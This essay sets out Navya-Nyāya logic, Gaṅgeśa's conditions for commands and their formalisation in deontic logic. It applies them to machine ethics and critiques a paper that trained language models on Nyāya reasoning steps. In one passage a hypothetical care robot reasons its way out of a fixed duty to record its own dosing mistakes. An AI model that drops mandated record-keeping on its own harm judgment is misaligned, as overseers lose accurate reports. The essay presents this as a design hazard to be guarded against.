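If the rota lists a doctor as on duty and the leave calendar lists her as on holiday, the assistant has two opposing reasons, and neither conclusion counts as knowledge. Defeasible deontic logic gives a similar result when two rules block each other and neither has priority.

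Gaṅgeśa devoted more than a tenth of his long chapter on inference to the "additional condition" (*upādhi*), which exposes a hidden deviation. Suppose someone argues that a place has smoke because it has fire. The additional condition is wet fuel. Write H for the reason (fire), S for what it is meant to prove (smoke) and U for the additional condition:

1. ∀x(Sx → Ux). Wherever there is smoke, there is wet fuel.
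2. ∃x(Hx ∧ ¬Ux). Something has fire but no wet fuel, such as a red-hot iron ball.
3. By line 1, that thing has no smoke either.
4. So ∃x(Hx ∧ ¬Sx). There can be fire without smoke, and the inference fails.

The assistant might make the same mistake by inferring that a requester is treating the patient because she has a hospital login. Everyone who treats the patient has access to his ward, but the hospital's accountants have logins without that access, so a login is not enough to support the inference. The encyclopedia adds that combining the original reason with the additional condition can restore the conclusion, as when we infer smoke from fire and wet fuel. The definition does not guarantee this, because a cleaner may have both a login and access to the ward without treating the patient.

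### Properties, locations and delimiters

Navya-Nyāya philosophers developed a technical form of Sanskrit for stating such claims precisely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Philosophy in Early Modern India*, Navya-Nyāya arose in the 11th or 12th century, when Nyāya merged with Vaiśeṣika, a school concerned mainly with what kinds of things exist. The technical language describes the world in terms of properties and the places where they occur.

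"There is no pot on the floor" becomes, roughly, "The floor is the location of an absence whose counterpositive is delimited by potness." The absence is a property of the floor. The counterpositive is the thing that is absent, and the delimiter is the description under which it is absent. If someone removes a blue pot and leaves a red one, the floor has an absence delimited by blue-potness, but not one delimited by potness.

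Delimiters matter for defining pervasion. If fire pervaded smoke only when no fire was absent from any place with smoke, the stock example would fail, because the kitchen fire is absent from the mountain and the mountain fire is absent from the kitchen. Gaṅgeśa rejected 24 definitions before giving his own. In C. Goekoop's paraphrase, which the encyclopedia quotes, smoke must share a location with fire, and fire as a class must not be completely absent from any location of smoke. A particular fire can be absent from a smoky place without violating this definition, because the absence has to be delimited by fireness.

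In modern symbols, the pervasion is ∀x(Hx → Sx). This formula works for smoke but doesn't show the purpose of the word "completely". Nyāya authors hold that when a monkey sits in a tree, the tree both has contact with the monkey, in its branches, and lacks that contact, at its roots. In ordinary predicate logic, saying that the tree both has and lacks a property is a contradiction. Gaṅgeśa worded his definition to allow for such properties.

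Modern scholars have been translating this language into symbols since the mid-20th century. Daniel Ingalls published an early attempt in 1951, and Bimal Krishna Matilal's 1968 book on negation used modern logic to analyse absences. In 2008, Jonardon Ganeri proposed a formal version of the technical language itself. Eberhard Guhe has connected the additional condition with the philosopher John Pollock's theory of defeasible reasoning, in which new information can undercut an argument without contradicting its premises. Ciabattoni, Freschi and colleagues (2017) noted that the formal analyses of Navya-Nyāya had left out deontic operators, which express notions such as duty.

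Scholars disagree about whether this is formal logic. It resembles formal logic in that a pervasion works as a universal premise, and the argument from an additional condition is valid whatever H, S and U stand for. But Nyāya authors did not separate an argument's validity from the truth of its premises. If someone mistakes mist for smoke and infers a fire that happens to be there, a modern logician would call the argument valid, with a false premise and a true conclusion. For Gaṅgeśa, no inference took place, because the person did not come to know anything. Two of the five defects also depend on what people already know or can argue, rather than on the argument's form. Nyāya is therefore better described as a theory of knowledge that contains some logic. A theorem prover can reproduce the step from the reason and the rule to the conclusion, but it cannot establish that what the camera recorded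 was smoke.

### What a command tells its hearer

Later Nyāya authors analysed commands by asking what a person must know before acting. David (2013), in *Action Theory and Scriptural Exegesis in Early Advaita-Vedānta (1)*, cites a report of their answer by Khaṇḍadeva, a Mīmāṃsā author who wrote in Benares around 1640. The act must meet three conditions, each with an example of something people do not normally do because it fails that condition:

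- The agent can do it. Touching the moon might be desirable and would do no harm, but nobody can manage it.
- It is a means to something the agent desires. Going round in circles is possible and harmless, but useless.
- It brings no strong undesired consequence. Honey mixed with poison is available and tastes good, but it kills.

van Berkel and colleagues attribute the same analysis to Gaṅgeśa, and put the last condition as a comparison: the act must lead to more benefits than disadvantages. They find all three conditions in Maṇḍana, though this one only implicitly. David traces the condition about ability to the Prābhākara author Śālikanātha and the one about desire to Maṇḍana, whose theories people had long considered incompatible. He thinks the condition about harm probably entered the discussion much later.

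On this analysis, a command is true if the act meets the conditions and false if it does not. Gaṅgeśa thus handles the imperative's lack of a truth value, a difficulty known as Jørgensen's dilemma, by turning the imperative into a statement. Srinivasan's MIRA instead introduces new values.

The Śyena, a sacrifice meant to kill an enemy, meets the conditions about ability and desire but does more harm than good, so Gaṅgeśa concluded that one should avoid it. Yet a Vedic sentence prescribes the Śyena, and if every command communicates that all three conditions are met, part of what this one communicates is false. To preserve the Veda's reliability, a reader would have to say that this command communicates less than others.

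Prābhākara authors objected to basing commands on results at all. Shah's *Indian Logic Part 03* reports their view that a command has no force of its own if it works by pointing to heaven, and that scripture is not so weak that it has to tempt people. The earlier Nyāya author Jayanta agreed that a command must impel. According to Shah, Jayanta held that an elective command addresses only people who want its result, and that these people do obey it.

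Fixed duties, such as daily worship at twilight, are harder to explain this way because the command mentions no result. The 17th-century Nyāya author Viśvanātha proposed that the result is the destruction of sins and attainment of the world of Brahman. According to Wisdom Library, a result was needed because people make no effort unless they know that an act leads to something they desire, however often the Veda calls it a duty.

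### Gaṅgeśa's conditions in action deontic logic

In 2021, Guhe modelled Gaṅgeśa's analysis in an existing system, the action deontic logic of Alessandro Giordani and Ilaria Canavotto. As Giordani and Canavotto, in *Basic Action Deontic Logic*, explain, the system separates an ideal world, in which nobody breaks any norm, from the best worlds an agent can reach by acting now. In its notation:

- [α]φ means that every way of performing act α leads to φ, and ⟨α⟩φ that some way does.
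- R(α) means that the result of α holds, whether or not anyone brought it about.
- [↑]φ means that φ holds in all the best worlds the agent can reach, and ⟨↑⟩φ that it holds in at least one.

The following is a reconstruction of the three conditions in this logic, not a transcription of Guhe's formulas. For an act α and a desired result φ:

- ⟨α⟩⊤. The agent can perform α.
- [α]φ. Performing α guarantees φ.
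- ⟨↑⟩R(α). The result of α holds in at least one of the best worlds the agent can reach.

The first formula is needed because [α]φ is automatically true when α is impossible, so without it touching the moon would count as a means to everything. The second formula also admits too much. Going round in circles all night would count as a means to the sunrise, because the sun rises whatever one does. The Vienna team's definition of an instrument for Maṇḍana has the same gap. Adding ¬[1]φ, which means that not every available act guarantees φ, would close the gap here.

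The third formula is Giordani and Canavotto's definition of a conditionally permitted act. An act that fails it is conditionally forbidden, written F(α). The Śyena fails as follows:

1. □(R(Śyena) → harm). The result of the Śyena always involves harm.
2. [↑]¬harm. The best worlds the person can reach contain no harm.
3. [↑](R(Śyena) → harm). This follows from line 1, because whatever holds in all possible worlds holds in the best reachable ones.
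4. [↑]¬R(Śyena), from lines 2 and 3.
5. So ⟨↑⟩R(Śyena) is false, and F(Śyena).

All this is consistent with the Śyena being possible and guaranteeing the enemy's death. But someone has to weigh the death against the desire for it and supply the result in line 2, because the logic does not include that step.

The reconstructed logic also departs from Gaṅgeśa by comparing the worlds an act leads to with the other reachable worlds, whereas he compares an act's harm with its own benefit. Suppose two pills cure a headache and one also causes slight drowsiness. Both meet Gaṅgeśa's condition, but if worlds without drowsiness are better, the logic permits only the other pill. The difference is greater when every option does more harm than good, as when a car cannot avoid hitting somebody. Gaṅgeśa's condition then rules out every option, but the logic always leaves at least one best reachable world,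 so it never forbids both an act and its omission.

This also affects the Śyena. If the decision to kill is irreversible and every reachable world contains a death, line 2 is false. The best remaining worlds might be those in which the victim suffers least, and if the Śyena brings these about, it is permitted. Veṅkaṭanātha would agree, but Gaṅgeśa's own condition permits it only if the benefit outweighs the harm.

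Van Berkel and colleagues contrast their method of extracting a logic from the texts with Guhe's, which adapts a ready-made one. They consider the logic he chose needlessly complex for Maṇḍana and warn that it might impose unwanted conditions. The headache pill example shows that this can happen, at least if we write the third condition as above. But the two methods differ only in degree, since van Berkel and colleagues themselves based their account of Maṇḍana on a simple action language that one of them had helped to develop for von Wright's idea of an instrument. A ready-made logic also has the advantage that a poor fit is easier to notice, because nobody designed it to suit Gaṅgeśa.

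### Weighing harm against duty

The condition about harm would save someone specifying a machine's duties from listing every exception. Suppose a care-home robot is told, "Give Mr Rao his painkiller at eight," and then learns that he has just taken a sedative that makes the painkiller dangerous. The specificity calculus would need a rule about sedatives. Under Gaṅgeśa's analysis, the instruction is false on this occasion, and the robot should not carry it out.

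The same condition weakens duties that are supposed to hold whatever the result. A robot that must record every dose, including its mistakes, might conclude that recording a harmless mistake would upset the family and help nobody. The instruction to record it would then be false too. People write such rules partly to keep the robot from making this calculation. The Prābhākara objection applies here. If the result is the only reason to obey, the command adds nothing to what a prudent agent would do anyway.

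Other philosophers held that people act only when they know that an act will cause no greater harm. Viśvanātha replied that people sometimes act without this knowledge, and that awareness of a greater harm merely stops them. He was explaining human behaviour, but a designer would have to choose one of these views as a policy. If the robot does not know whether Mr Rao is allergic to a new drug, the first policy makes it wait and the second lets it go ahead. In Viśvanātha's own example, an angry man eats poisoned food because rage has made him forget the danger. The second policy would allow a similar mistake, so it is safe only if the robot looks for harms.

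A designer must also decide whose harm counts. In the poisoned honey example, the person who enjoys the honey is also the one who dies. Harm to others enters the calculation because the person who causes it will suffer for it later, in hell or through bad karma. A robot won't suffer in this way, so to keep it from hurting bystanders, a designer would have to count their injuries directly or attach a penalty to them. A large enough benefit could then outweigh the penalty, as a large fare could outweigh the penalty for a violation in Alcaraz's taxi example. Maṇḍana avoided this problem by holding that no worldly gain can outweigh bad karma, but that is no longer an ordinary weighing of results.

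Nyāya's account of testimony offers a partial remedy. *Indian Logic Part 03* explains that Vedic prohibitions usually mention no result, and that people obey them because they trust the Veda and so assume that the forbidden act has a bad result. A robot could likewise treat a ban from a trustworthy author as evidence of a harm it cannot detect, and include that harm in its calculation. It would then record its mistakes even when it could see no benefit in doing so. But a strong enough argument can defeat testimony, and a robot that reasons badly may find one. The designer could prevent this by marking some duties as fixed and leaving them out of the calculation. The distinction between fixed duties and others comes from Mīmāṃsā and is not part of Gaṅgeśa's three conditions.

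## Pramana: a language model trained on Nyāya steps of reasoning

In *Pramana*, Sathish (2026) trained two small language models to write out their reasoning in steps drawn from Nyāya. Sathish wanted the models to name the source of each claim and test their conclusions, instead of asserting things with unfounded confidence. The paper reports that the larger model answered all ten test problems correctly, but its problem-by-problem results show a correct answer for only four.

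### One puzzle in six phases

One test problem is about three pet owners, Alice, Bob and Carol. One of them owns a cat, another a dog and the third a fish. Alice does not have the dog, Bob has the cat, and Carol does not have the fish. The larger model wrote the six required sections:

1. Doubt. The model has to choose one of five types of doubt. It chose conflicting testimony, explaining that it had to determine who has which pet.
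2. Knowledge sources. Under perception, it listed the three facts. Under inference, it worked out that Alice has the fish and Carol the dog. Under comparison, it called this a standard assignment problem. Under testimony, it gave the rule that someone who cannot have one item must have one of the others.
3. Five-member argument. It stated the solution as its thesis, gave the three facts as the reason, repeated the rule, applied it to Alice and Carol, and concluded that the thesis was true.
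4. Counterfactual test. It supposed that Alice does not have the fish or Carol does not have the dog, and said that this would contradict the facts.
5. Fallacy check. It wrote "No" after the names of five fallacies.
6. Conclusion. It gave the solution again, with high confidence. The template also lets a model say that the evidence is insufficient.

The answer is right and the output passed the automatic format check, but much of the reasoning is poor by Sathish's own standards. The paper assigns puzzles like this to a different type of doubt than the model did, one in which several people share a property. It also calls a concrete example a critical requirement of the five-member argument, and the model gave none. The rule implies only that Alice has the cat or the fish, and the model skipped the step that excludes the cat. A proper counterfactual test would have shown that without the fish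 Alice has no pet, since Bob has the cat and she cannot have the dog. The model had already solved the puzzle in the second phase, so the other four phases added almost nothing.

The fixed sequence is Sathish's adaptation, and it changes some Nyāya concepts. In Nyāya, a fact that somebody states in a puzzle would be testimony, but Sathish counts it as perception and reserves testimony for general principles such as the laws of logic. This removes the question of whether to trust the speaker.

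The paper also describes Navya-Nyāya as 2,500 years old, which is roughly the age it gives for the older school's *Nyāya-sūtra*. It dates Gaṅgeśa's main work to 1325, so its figure for Navya-Nyāya is about 1,800 years too high. The template takes little from the later school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Gaṅgeśa's definitions of knowledge and pervasion among his major accomplishments, but the format check only requires a rule of the form "Wherever X, there is Y".

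### Training on 20 and 55 examples

In the first stage, Sathish trained Llama 3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using a set of 20 puzzles with six-phase solutions. The second stage used 55 examples and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and had already been trained on a larger model's step-by-step reasoning. Sathish held out a fifth of each set to monitor the training. The puzzles involved assigning items to people, finding truth values, ordering things, sorting them into sets, and chaining several deductions. The prompt listed the required sections and included an empty template.

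Five of the 55 solutions were deliberately flawed; one had a circular counterfactual test. Sathish labelled them in a file header, but the training text began after the header. If this description is accurate, the model learned to imitate the flawed solutions just as it did the good ones.

The ten test problems were not entirely new either. The pet puzzle is a training example with the cat and the dog swapped. Two other test problems have the same identification numbers as examples from the original 20. These two may have been among the examples held out of training, but the paper does not establish this.

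### Ten correct answers or four?

| | Llama, 3 billion parameters | DeepSeek, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the required format | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct answers, as announced | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Correct answers in the problem-by-problem results | 2 of 4 graded | 4 of 4 graded |
| Correct before training, with short outputs | 0% | 40% |
| Correct after training, with short outputs | 20% | 40% |

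For both models, the problem-by-problem results include grades for only the four outputs in the required format, and the other six are left blank. The breakdown by puzzle type also adds up to four correct answers out of ten, with none on the truth-value and ordering puzzles. Sathish gives a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 100% for the larger model, which is exactly the standard Wilson interval for four out of four. For ten out of ten, the interval would start at 72%.

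Some of the six ungraded outputs may have been right. In a seating puzzle, the model worked out the correct arrangement before its output broke off, and the paper lists that output's correctness as "unknown". The published results therefore show only that the true score is between four and ten.

The grading method adds to the uncertainty. A program looks for a phrase such as "Final Answer" or, if there is none, takes the last line that is not a heading, and compares its words with the reference answer. If the comparison ignores word order, "Alice has the fish and Carol has the dog" matches "Alice has the dog and Carol has the fish". Sathish reports checking all the judgments by hand, which should catch such errors. But one of the smaller model's answers is counted as correct in one list and incorrect in another, even though it is identical to the printed reference answer.

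Even ten correct answers out of ten would be weak evidence. A model that solves 69% of such puzzles would get all ten right about once in forty attempts, so a true rate as low as 69% is just compatible with that result at the usual 95% level. By the same calculation, four out of four is compatible with a true rate as low as about 40%.

The comparison with the untrained models matters most, because the larger one could already reason. It scored 40% both before and after the Nyāya training. However, Sathish stopped these outputs after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the paper estimates that a full six-phase solution needs 850 to 1,650. The trained model may therefore have been cut off before reaching its conclusion, which makes the comparison a poor test of the training. The paper contains no full-length comparison across all ten problems, but it prints one example in which a base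 model gets the pet puzzle wrong and the trained model gets it right.

Sathish's ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system, varied only whether the prompt included the format instructions and how much randomness the model used in choosing words. They did not test the Nyāya phases. With the instructions, the larger model scored 20% without randomness and 30% with it. Without the instructions, it scored 10% and 20%, respectively. A ten-point difference represents one problem. The outputs stopped after 128 tokens, but Sathish estimates that the first two phases need 250 to 500.

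Sathish acknowledges four limits: the test set is small, the larger model follows the format no better than the smaller one, the work covers only formal logic, and the solutions are long. The paper gives their length as about 3,200 tokens, ten times that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This figure is doubtful, because the paper also reports average lengths of over 1,000 tokens for outputs capped at 256. Both figures are probably character counts, in which case the solutions are closer to 800 tokens, or about three times the usual length.

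Sathish also planned to have a language model grade the quality of each phase and a theorem prover check the logic, but used neither on these outputs. The format check can confirm that an output has a fallacy section, but not that the model looked for fallacies.

### Whether the phases produce the answer

Sathish omits "preliminary reasoning text" from two of the printed outputs. The model wrote this text before the first phase, although the instructions forbid it. The model may have solved the puzzle there and filled in the six sections afterwards. If so, anyone who audits the sections is reading an account written after the model had reached its answer.

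Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much models depend on their written steps. They took solutions that had led to correct answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. The changed step led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, but in 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The written steps therefore had little influence where the model found the problem easy. A distilled DeepSeek model closely related to the one in Pramana was less likely to carry such errors forward. Jia and Mu stress that their method measures whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation.

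In other settings, written reasoning can have a large effect on a model's answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models. The share of responses containing an item that the models almost always included without the hints fell by 73 to 92 percentage points.

Pramana would need its own test of this kind. In the pet puzzle, a researcher could change "Bob has the cat" to "Bob has the dog" in the knowledge-source phase, alter the inferences to match, delete the later phases, and let the model continue. If the model relies on that phase, it should now conclude that Carol has the cat. If it still gives the original answer without remarking on the change, it did not get the answer from that phase.

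### Separating Nyāya from structure

If a full-length test did show an improvement, it might come from working in sections, whatever the sections contain. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a model trained on solutions with 70% of their digits corrupted scored only 4.3% below one trained on correct solutions. Deleting, inserting or shuffling steps lowered the score far more. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), replacing meaningful section labels with arbitrary words made little difference, but removing the section markers caused a sharp drop.

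A better experiment would train the same model on the same puzzles in several versions, with solutions of equal length:

- the six Nyāya phases as they are;
- the same text under the headings "Part 1" to "Part 6";
- a generic checklist: restate the problem, list the facts, solve it, check the solution, look for mistakes, answer;
- the Nyāya phases with the labels for knowledge sources assigned at random;
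- ordinary prose without sections.

If the Nyāya version outperformed only the prose version, dividing the reasoning into sections would be enough to explain the result. It would have to outperform the generic checklist to show that the Nyāya content helps, and the version with random labels to show that identifying the source of a claim matters. The difference between the first two versions would measure the effect of the names alone. Removing one phase at a time would show which phases contribute.

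The untrained model should be given the same test, with and without the template in its prompt. A version trained on answers alone would be a misleading control, because *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that training on data without written reasoning can damage a model's ability to produce it. The Nyāya version might then score higher only because training had made the control worse.

Each version would need to be tested on about 300 new problems to detect a rise from 70% to 80% correct with reasonable reliability. Cost is a minor obstacle, since Sathish reports that the second stage of training took 17 minutes and cost 71 cents. Sathish has since used a stricter design to test a different Indian framework on creative writing and other creative tasks. TechNektar's *Pratyabhijñā Creative Engine* (2026) describes this comparison of the framework with a bare model, which included a generic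 two-pass revision as a control. The pooled advantage over the bare model was small (an effect size of 0.14), and its confidence interval included zero.

Sathish's main argument for the six phases is that people can inspect them, so the experiment should also give readers faulty solutions in each format and count how many errors they find. *Position* (2025), a paper on interpreting models' reasoning traces, reports that the traces users found easiest to follow did not produce the most accurate models. A format might therefore help readers without making the model more accurate.

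The choice of problems matters as much as the controls. In Pramana's logic puzzles every stated fact is true, so a model doesn't need to check where a fact came from, and none of the puzzles is about what someone ought to do. A fairer test of Nyāya would include unreliable witnesses, conflicting records and cases where the right answer is that nobody can tell. For machine ethics, the test could include requests for patient records, made to the hospital assistant by people who may or may not be treating the patient. The researchers could then count the records the assistant wrongly releases and those it wrongly withholds.
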